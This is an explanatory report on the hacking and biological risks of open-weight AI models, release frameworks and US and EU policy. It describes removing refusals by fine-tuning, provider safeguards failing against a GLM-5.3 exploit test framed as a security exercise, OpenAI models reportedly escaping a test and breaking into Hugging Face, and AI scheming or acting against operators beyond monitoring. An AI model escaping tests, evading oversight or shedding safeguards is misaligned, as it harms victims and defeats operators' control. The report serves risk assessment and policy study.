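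These samples are too small to show which model is better, because one that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The table does show that both can sometimes break through a network with ordinary protections, at a cost of about $42 for each of Kimi's successful runs. AISI had switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 but tested Kimi as Moonshot supplied it, and Kimi did not refuse any requests.

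Moonshot's attempt to reduce hacking skills may still have had some effect, because AISI did not test exploit development, the skill Moonshot says it reduced. Moving through a network depends more on planning, using standard tools and recovering from mistakes, which a model can learn from many other kinds of work. A developer can therefore weaken one hacking skill and still release a model that is very good at another.

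OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. If they do, organisations whose well-secured networks can now stop an open-weight model have about a year at most to strengthen those networks.

### Why the estimates differ

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
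|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Exploit attempts reported by Blanco | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4½ months |

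Much of the spread comes from the choice of tasks. GLM-5.3 is strongest at finding flaws. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) noted that it beat leading American models on CyberGym, which tests that skill, but did less well than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks. A test of that skill alone will therefore give a shorter lag than an index that averages several skills. Cloutier and colleagues add that every benchmark reflects the period in which it was designed. Once both models solve nearly all of an old test, it shows no gap between them, even if the real gap is large.

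The lag also depends on the date it is measured from. Suppose an open-weight model matches a four-month-old closed model on the day it comes out. Two months later, if nobody has released a better open-weight model, the lag is six months. Epoch AI published its estimate in October, two months after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) compares "today's best open-weight model" with closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. If the researchers counted back from October, the lag when GLM-5.3 was announced would have been between 4 and 5 months, close to the other results.

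Results also depend on how many tokens a model may use. In a study that The Decoder describes, Lyptus Research rated models by the length of the hacking tasks they could complete, measured in the time a human expert would need. That length has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were also about 5.7 months behind closed ones, so they could handle tasks about half as long. But when Lyptus let GPT-5.3-Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. If open-weight models gain as much, a patient attacker could more than make up for the lag by using more tokens.

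For preparing defences, the exact length of the lag between closed and open models matters less than how much more capable open models become when it ends. AISI found some of the largest leaps in hacking ability it had ever seen in two closed models from April 2026. The lag stayed roughly the same afterwards, and by November an open-weight model had abilities that no model, open or closed, had shown at the start of the year.

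The ranges are easier than many real networks. They have no staff watching for intruders, no automatic response to an attack and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The designers also deliberately built a route through every range except the hardest. On the other hand, AISI did not tune the open-weight models to improve their performance, as a determined attacker might. The models also worked alone, whereas a criminal can step in whenever a model gets stuck.

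Hardware is a real but limited obstacle. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, would fill 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of about 18 high-end chips with 80 gigabytes each. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and would fit on three. Most attackers would not need to buy chips, because they could pay a hosting company to run the model. Hardware costs mainly affect those who want nobody to see their requests.

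### The lag in biology

Much less is known about the lag in biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests. The closest proxy is the lag in general ability, which Epoch AI estimates has averaged four months since January 2026. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to estimate a lag of four to eight months.

A model's general ability is a reasonable guide to what it knows about biology, as it was for gpt-oss, unless the developer strictly filtered the training data. Strict filtering could lengthen the lag, at least for people who do not retrain the model.

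Knowledge is also an incomplete measure of danger, because making a pathogen requires successful laboratory work. When it announced the same AISI report, the UK government said that AI systems already outperform researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at lab work that was previously beyond them. To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones in providing that help, researchers would have to observe novices doing lab work with each kind of model, which takes far longer than running a benchmark.

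### What can be patched and what cannot

Publishing dangerous knowledge can help defenders as well as attackers. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), set out what determines who gains more. Attackers gain more if they would not have learned the same thing anyway and can put it to use. Defenders gain more if they have the resources to look for a solution, a good one exists and it can quickly reach everyone who needs it.

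Disclosing a software flaw tends to help defenders, because a company that learns of a flaw can usually write a patch within days or weeks and send it to millions of computers. Security researchers therefore generally favour disclosure, often after giving the company a head start. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against adopting the same rule without checking that these conditions hold for AI.

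In biology, publishing a way to make a virus more dangerous often does not give defenders a way to protect people from it. The first Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year to reach the public, which was exceptionally fast, and distributing them took much longer. A warning of 4 to 7 months is useful to a software company, but it is too short to develop a vaccine and vaccinate a population.

Releasing a model that finds software flaws also differs from disclosing a single flaw. A researcher who finds one bug can report it to the company and wait for the repair, but releasing such a model makes an unknown number of bugs easier to find, in products whose makers may not know they are affected. Defenders get the usual head start only if they run the model first. Project Glasswing gave them several months with Mythos Preview before an open-weight equivalent arrived, and they found more than 10,000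 flaws in important software. Z.ai gave its partners two weeks with GLM-5.3.

### Defenders use open models too

Z.ai argues that advanced tools should be available to people who write open-source software and to small security teams, not just to customers of a few closed developers. Many such teams cannot get into a programme like Glasswing or pay for a closed model to read all their code. Alongside GLM-5.3, the company launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for weaknesses, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Z.ai says the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including 1,097 that it rated as medium or high severity. Some had gone unnoticed by human reviewers for about 40 years.

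Someone still has to confirm each of those flaws, write a fix and persuade users to install it. If such flaws become easy to find, the volunteers who maintain free software could get more reports than they can handle, while an attacker needs only one usable flaw.

Open-weight models have also helped defend against an attack. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. He has a stake in the argument because his company's business is hosting open models, but the incident is still an example of one helping a victim.

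Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk management, told The Next Web that Delangue's claim was overstated. He argued that hospitals cannot adapt as fast as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week. Hospitals run old equipment that they cannot easily switch off to update, and few have security staff to operate a new model. Delangue's argument works best for technology companies, which can adopt new defences about as fast as attackers adopt new tools.

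### The gap before a patch arrives

Even when a software maker fixes a flaw quickly, its users remain exposed for a while. Firefox is open source, so when its developer, Mozilla, repairs a flaw, the repair often appears in the public code before users receive the update. Security specialists call the time between the two the patch gap. During it, an attacker can compare the new code with the old and work out how to exploit versions that lack the repair. In the past, this took considerable time and expertise.

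Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox. They gave it only the information available when each version came out and up to 48 hours per version. The model studied the pending fixes, developed an attack on one of the flaws, diagnosed its own crashes and dropped approaches that failed. It produced a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. The attack worked on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

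A single flaw was not enough, because Firefox has further protections around its memory. All the attacks on the most recent versions also used a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported to Mozilla. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. The same method failed against Chrome, although Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 on computing. They caution that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

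None of the providers' safeguards, including Z.ai's own, stopped the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but a real attacker could have made the same claim. Most people use large open-weight models through hosting companies, and this result suggests that those companies currently add little protection.

The experiment shows how open-source software and open AI models can be risky in combination. Publishing code lets many people check it, as Goertzel and Pitt hoped, but it also lets attackers see where the latest repairs are. Keeping code private offers less protection than it used to. Ament and colleagues note that Anthropic has used Mythos to recover the same kind of information from compiled Windows programs, though they have not tested whether open-weight models can do this.

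Software makers can shorten the gap. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, and Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. Big browser makers can probably keep up, but makers of industrial controllers, medical devices and cheap home routers often cannot, since many of their products rarely or never receive updates. A software flaw in those devices resembles a biological danger, because a fix may exist and still not reach the people who need it. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

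### Whether a finished model changes who can do harm

Goertzel and Pitt argued in 2012 that terrorist groups seldom turn advanced published science into working machines. A model that writes and corrects its own exploits does much of that work for them. In the Firefox experiment, turning published information into a working attack cost about $1,000 and took less than two days.

Amateurs still face some obstacles. Ament and colleagues wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but they spent more than $100,000, partly on building a realistic environment in which the model could test its attacks, which an amateur might not know how to do. However, a skilled person has to do it only once and can then sell or publish the result, just as people already share models with their refusals removed.

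The claim also fits terrorists better than thieves. Ransomware gangs hack for money and already buy and adapt tools, so they have never had much trouble turning available technology into attacks. A capable open-weight model mostly lowers their costs and lets them attack more targets. It may make the greatest difference to people who have a motive and some technical ability but could not previously have carried out a 20-hour attack without help.

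In biology, a model can explain a procedure or suggest why an experiment failed, but someone still has to obtain the materials, handle them safely and repeat delicate steps until they work. How much a model increases the danger depends on why malicious groups have made so little use of published biology. If they lack expertise, as Goertzel and Pitt supposed, a model that supplies it removes much of the protection. If they mostly prefer guns and bombs because these are simple and reliable, better advice on biology will make little difference. We cannot tell from the historical record which explanation is right, because until recently a group that wanted expert help had to recruit an expert.

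## How developers decide whether a release adds risk

OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 in 2019 because of what people might do with it. Developers now tend to ask a narrower question, which is what people could do with a new model that they cannot do already. The answer is the release's marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm weights each possible harm by its probability. Suppose a model would help criminals steal an extra $3 million a month, and another company will publish an equally capable model in four months. Releasing the first model adds about $12 million of harm, because after four months the criminals would have a substitute. If the substitute is already public, the release adds almost nothing. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the comparison, and a model that looks dangerous compared with a search engine can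 look harmless compared with an open-weight model released last month.

### Six steps for one threat

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of an open-weight model. Several of the researchers worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. The table gives their assessment of one threat, attackers who use a model to search software for flaws.

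| Step | Question | Answer in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or state-backed teams would automate the search for flaws |
| Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open models? | Attackers already have automated tools, and need only one flaw while defenders must cover them all |
| Existing defences | What protects people now? | Several layers of security, defenders who run the same tools first, and rewards for reporting flaws |
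| Added risk | What do open models change? | No known case of attackers succeeding with one |
| Ease of defence | Can defenders adapt? | Yes, since models can also help them find flaws and spot attacks |
| Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in them, and stronger models do not upset the balance |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They also doubted that a closed model's provider could reliably tell a criminal's search for flaws from a security team's. For fake nude images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk and no easy defence. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop.

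The 2024 assessment's answer on software flaws is now out of date, so a developer that relied on it today would be judging its model against conditions that have since changed. In autumn 2026, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's pending fixes into working attacks in a researchers' test. One assumption in the last row has held up fairly well, because selected defenders had Claude Mythos Preview months before an open-weight equivalent existed. The main dispute now is whether stronger models upset the balance between attack and defence.

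Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their steps and found six incomplete. A researcher might show, for example, that a language model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens without checking whether the same information is on the web. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger.

In the meantime, whether a developer should release a model depends on who has the burden of proof. If critics must show that a release adds risk, six of the seven studies did not give developers sufficient reason to hold back. CFG puts the burden on developers and wants them to open an advanced model only when they have credible evidence that they can keep its risks under control.

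### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version of it that an outsider could make. Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often their models refused harmful requests, but this is a poor measure of risk when an attacker can remove the refusals. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million, enough to retrain gpt-oss extensively but not to build a comparable model from scratch.

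OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss looked at the risks in biology and hacking. The company also tracks a third danger, AI that improves itself, but left it out because it thought gpt-oss was nowhere near a dangerous level.

OpenAI researchers compared the altered gpt-oss on biology with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. They used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to represent what someone might get by evading its safeguards. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability under its internal safety rules. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they already have, in creating known biological threats.

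| Tests | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one, worse on the others | Clearly better on one, about level or slightly better on the others |
| Biology, four tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About level on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Hacking | Level or worse | Not compared |

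The altered model answered written questions about biology very well but fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In hacking, the extra training barely helped. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level competition problem to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching published code for flaws, but would risk discovery by making them on a live system. In simulated networks, every model, including o3, failed without hints.

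OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, without significantly advancing the frontier. This conclusion contributed to its decision to release the model.

OpenAI did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training, so the study probably understates their danger and overstates how much gpt-oss added. It may also understate the danger of gpt-oss itself, because an attacker with better data or tools might get more out of it than OpenAI did. Equal scores for gpt-oss and o3 do not mean equal risk, because someone who misuses o3 has to get past its safeguards each time and may lose the account, while someone with an altered copy of gpt-oss faces neither problem.

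OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise its method. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR's suggestions led OpenAI to correct one of the biology tests, which had overestimated the models' performance. But OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its account of the review.

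### Thinking Machines and Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, the company of former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company is betting that businesses care less about having the smartest model than one they can customize. The company acknowledged that Inkling was not the strongest model available.

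Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company assessed the risk of releasing its model Inkling. Its own staff ran three groups of tests. The first covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and measured what Inkling knew and whether it could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered a wide range of harmful requests, including tasks in which the model used software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. In each group, Inkling's results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

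Four outside organisations tested it before release:

- Scale AI looked for ways to make the model break the company's rules for its behaviour.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for signs that the model would scheme, sabotage work or recognise that it was in a test.

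Thinking Machines also ran its own worst-case study, fine-tuning Inkling to bring out its most dangerous abilities. According to the *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the tests included versions with refusals suppressed. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. The model still sometimes complied with harmful requests presented as role-play.

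General test scores support that conclusion. On Terminal-Bench, a test of working through a computer's command line, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 solved 82.7% of the problems and Inkling solved 63.8%. GLM-5.2 was already public, so a hacker would have had little reason to prefer Inkling. But a weaker model can still add risk if it is easier to use. Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, might help someone cause harm.

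The company's general rule is to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. A developer might begin with a monitored interface, then offer fine-tuning on its own servers or access for vetted defenders, and publish the weights only if the results at each stage are reassuring. It could also hold a model back until defences improve. For Inkling, the most open option was to publish the weights.

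The rule lets the company decide how much evidence is enough, and the company has a commercial interest in the answer. Thinking Machines published its explanation 16 days after it released the weights, too late for criticism from outsiders to change the decision.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026 Tse and colleagues proposed a way of setting risk limits specifically for open-weight models close to the frontier. They ask developers to consider four dimensions together:

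- The deployment environment is where, by whom and under what rules the model will run. A company that hosts its model can control much of this, but people may put a downloaded model into anything from a hobby project to a hospital system.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause harm. The possible attackers range from ordinary users with ready-made tools to groups with as much money and expertise as the developer.
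- The enabling capability is what the model makes possible. For open weights, the developer has to judge this by what a well-resourced attacker could get from the model after fine-tuning it.
- Societal resilience is how well people can withstand and recover from the harm. It improves, for instance, when companies that make DNA to order check each order for dangerous sequences.

A release crosses the limit when the first three dimensions together create more risk than society can absorb. Society's resilience can grow, so the same model might be too dangerous one year and acceptable a few years later. Resilience also varies between countries, which is a problem for open weights because a developer cannot release them only in the countries that are ready.

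Tse and colleagues argue that capability limits should be stricter for open-weight models than for closed ones. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a hosted model and its safeguards stop 90 of them. If the same 100 people download the weights and remove the safeguards, all of them can use the model's full ability. To keep the total harm the same, the open-weight model would have to be only a tenth as useful to each attacker. Tse and colleagues give no such figures and recommend "holistic judgment", so two careful reviewers could apply the framework to the same model and disagree.

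The result places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights with ordinary precautions, because even altered versions would pose an acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages. In the red zone, it should suspend the release.

The framework leaves out loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes this more likely than closed release, and they plan to add the risk if such evidence appears. The omission is defensible in a framework about the effects of openness, since a model that would deceive its operators would do so whether or not its weights were public.

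Even so, there is reason to expect open and closed models to differ. A developer can watch a closed model for such behaviour and shut it down, but can do neither with downloaded copies of an open-weight model. People can also retrain an open-weight model in ways that make it harder to control. However, outsiders may discover the problem sooner if they can study the weights. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, but Thinking Machines considered the danger serious enough to have Apollo Research test for it.

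### How Z.ai released its own model

Tse and colleagues present Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights as an example of staged release. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Concordia AI researcher Gabriel Wagner said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Wagner is not an independent judge, because he also gave feedback on the framework.

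The decision to publish the full weights at the end of those two weeks is harder to defend. Z.ai reported that the model's hacking abilities had developed faster than expected. *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports company figures for ExploitBench, which tests how well a model turns known flaws into attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. Kimi K3, the other leading open-weight model that summer, had scored 32% in the British and American institutes' assessment. On this measure, GLM-5.3 was well ahead of any model already available to download, which does not appear to have been true of gpt-oss or Inkling.

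GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to offset this. Fasano and colleagues judged that their weakness significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious users. The model is hard to place in the framework's green zone. If it belonged in the yellow zone, Z.ai would have needed lasting restrictions on access or safeguards that kept working after release.

Tse and colleagues also say that developers need to run worst-case tests, in which the model undergoes hostile fine-tuning, before releasing its weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai published the model's scores on ExploitBench and CyberGym. These scores are useful, but they do not measure how much more an attacker could get from the model by training it further.

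The framework came out about three months after the release, so Z.ai did not break a rule it had already adopted. Z.ai's next strong model will be a better test of whether the framework constrains the company, which helped write it.

### When each release raises the baseline

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each one becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose that ten releases each raise the total risk by 5%. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but by the end the total has risen by about 63%:

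1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

By the fifteenth release, the risk would be more than double its original level. In their study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single large step, and they advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

Something similar has happened in hacking. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. By November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro could take over a small simulated company network in three out of ten attempts. The networks were different, so the results are not directly comparable, but models have clearly improved. Between those dates, developers released a series of open-weight models, and they could have compared most of them with a recent rival.

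The problem can also arise in a single step. Two companies might have equally dangerous models ready, each expecting the other to publish. Each can argue that its own release adds no risk because the other model will be available anyway. If both act on this argument, the public faces a danger that neither company's assessment recorded. CFG observed in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to open. Under a marginal-risk test, that release would give the more cautious company a reason to publish too.

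Developers can respond by setting a fixed limit. Suppose a company decides never to publish a model that would bring the total risk to more than 30% above its starting level. In the example, five releases raise the risk by 28%, and a sixth would bring the total increase to 34%. The company would have to hold back the sixth model even though it adds no more than the others did. OpenAI's "High" level is a limit of this kind, because it depends on what a model can help people do, not on what rivals have released.

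A fixed limit works only if people know what it is. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for when a model reaches "High". OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical dangers, but did not share them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close gpt-oss came to those thresholds, or whether OpenAI might move them when a valuable model gets close.

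Other limits that seem fixed can rise with the technology. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose sorting AI systems into three tiers and banning public download of the weights in the top tier. They describe that tier as "at or near the frontier", although they also want tests of dangerous abilities to help define it. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend only light checks for open-weight models well below the closed frontier. As the frontier advances, a model that would once have needed an outside audit can qualify for a simplified test, even though it is no less useful to an attacker.

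A limit on releasing dangerous models also loses much of its purpose if only some developers follow it, because it then mostly determines who publishes first. Once a dangerous model is public, a company that withholds an equivalent one gives up the benefits of release and prevents little harm. Withholding it may still do some good by making further releases less normal, or by denying attackers a version that is cheaper to run.

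Another reply is that defences improve too. The 63% figure is based on defences staying the same. The table shows what happens if better defences reduce the total risk by a certain percentage after each release.

| Reduction from better defences after each release | Change in total risk after ten releases |
|---|---|
| None | +63% |
| 3% | +20% |
| 5% | −2% |

Small improvements in defence can therefore cancel out a series of small risks, provided the improvements arrive as often as the releases. Developers can help produce them. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's fine-tuning service, and one suggested subject is how to advance defensive abilities faster than offensive ones.

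How much credit a developer should get for better defences is difficult to judge. Researchers can measure a model's hacking ability in days, but nobody has a comparable test of how well the world's hospitals, banks and water companies would cope. Several developers might also cite the same improvement to justify their releases, which would count it more than once. Defences can also improve on average without protecting everyone, including the owners of old routers that never receive security updates. The argument is persuasive when defenders have already acted, but much less so when a developer only hopes that they will.

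### Benefits on the other side of the scale

A release that adds some risk may still be worthwhile. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework cannot settle a release decision by itself, because it does not account for the benefits of release or what people lose if the developer keeps the model closed. It also covers only dangers that someone has thought of.

Some of the benefits improve safety directly, such as research that needs access to the weights. Others are economic or political. For example, speakers of a language that large developers neglect can adapt a model to it. Kapoor and colleagues also value the freedom to decide how a model should behave. The developer of a closed model decides this for all its users, while people who have the weights can change the model's behavior themselves.

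A fair comparison treats benefits the same way as risks. If a release adds little danger because similar models are already available, it probably adds little benefit for the same reason. A developer that dismisses its model's risks as nothing new can claim credit only for what existing models lack, such as a more permissive licence, lower running costs or better performance in some language. Inkling's ability to handle audio might count, since many open-weight models work only with text or images.

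The benefits and harms of a release are both hard to measure. CFG found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, and had to infer their value from research on open-source software and open science. Privately run models leave little public trace, whether the user is a hospital or a criminal. Casper and colleagues point out that the difficulty of tracking downloaded models makes it hard to compare harms and benefits at all.

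The calculation is especially unreliable for rare disasters. Suppose a release would bring $200 million in benefits and a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million, so the release looks worthwhile. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $1 billion, five times the benefit. No existing test of a model can distinguish between those two probabilities. Developers could eventually check their estimates of online fraud against the number of crimes, but they might not learn that they had underestimated the risk of a pandemic until one had begun.

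## What governments can control before and after release

American export controls kept Anthropic's closed Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). No order can take a model offline once people have saved its weights, so rules for open-weight models have to target the developer before release, the sites that distribute copies, the organisations that use them, or the supply of chips.

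### American policy before Kimi K3

In 2023 President Joe Biden asked for advice on whether to restrict powerful models with public weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, responded in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with warning signs chosen in advance and act if the risks grew. It did not specify what level of risk should trigger restrictions.

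The Trump administration supported open models. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House praised their value to start-ups, researchers and businesses with confidential data, and said it hoped American ones would become a standard abroad. The plan left the decision to release a model to the developer, but told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate leading models for national security risks. This continued, in some form, the monitoring that NTIA had wanted.

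A year later, Chinese companies were making most of the strongest open-weight models, and officials who favoured openness had to decide whether they also favoured open models from China.

### The dispute of July 2026

On 20 July, three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration could ban the leading Chinese models. Parts of the government had apparently already tried to impose similar de facto bans, and Kimi K3 revived the effort.

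According to the law and policy site Just Security, officials floated a national emergency declaration to restrict commercial dealings in Chinese models, a ban on using the models in government systems, disclosure requirements, and warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. They also suggested applying export controls to what American companies import, an idea Just Security calls "puzzling".

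Beyond the security complaint, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions against companies that did this, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Harry Godfrey, whose Little Tech Association represents nearly 200 start-ups, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies".

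On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and others published an open letter defending open weights. It had 25 signatories when Fortune covered it that day. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed over the weekend. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft.

The signatories compare open weights with the open-source software of the 1980s, which now supports most of the internet. They concede that a developer loses control of released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban, because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They ask the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that they never mention China.

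The signatories also want protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms". This standard is reasonable for a product that its maker can withdraw, but harder to defend for released weights, because by the time anyone has demonstrated a serious harm, no one can recall the copies.

Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". A ban on their use by American businesses would protect companies like his from competition, he argued, but would not stop hostile governments or criminals. He asked for three other measures:

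- tighter limits on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and action against smuggling;
- a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation;
- mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

Amodei accepted much of the letter but rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years. His fear was not based on measurements, and he wanted testing to settle the question.

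The Chinese government warned the same day that it would answer any American penalties with its own. Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 25 companies to press for open models as "defensive assets", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

Amodei and the signatories disagreed less than the publicity suggested. Both sides opposed a ban and wanted targeted remedies for unlawful copying. They differed mainly over whether the government should require developers to test powerful models before publishing them.

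No general ban followed. In November, two House committee chairmen were still proposing narrower limits, and American companies were still running Chinese models.

### Training

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies, including foreign ones, that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, but exempts open-source models from some of these duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and information on how to use it, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The developer does not have to publish the training data or code, so some models can qualify even though they do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

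The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 deny the exemption to models whose licences forbid commercial use or require large users to negotiate separate terms. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, noted that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate such terms.

| Duty under the AI Act | Ordinary closed model | Ordinary open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
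|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A copyright policy and a public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and protection against theft | No | No | Yes |

"Systemic risk" means that a model is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies six operations by the number of parameters the model uses for each token and by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

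6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek-V3 was among the strongest open-weight models in the world when it came out in December 2024, but its training used only a third of the operations that the EU's AI Act sets as its threshold for systemic risk. Counting operations lets developers know before training starts which rules will apply. But the count is a poor guide to danger when efficient methods, including distillation, produce a capable model with little computing. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, if its staff notice the danger.

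These duties took effect for new models on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines are a weak deterrent to a foreign laboratory that gives its model away and earns nothing in Europe.

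Under the same guidelines, someone who changes a model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. This exempts small companies that fine-tune a model for their own work. It also exempts people who remove safeguards, because doing so takes a tiny fraction of the original computing. Governments can still prosecute those people for what they do with the altered model.

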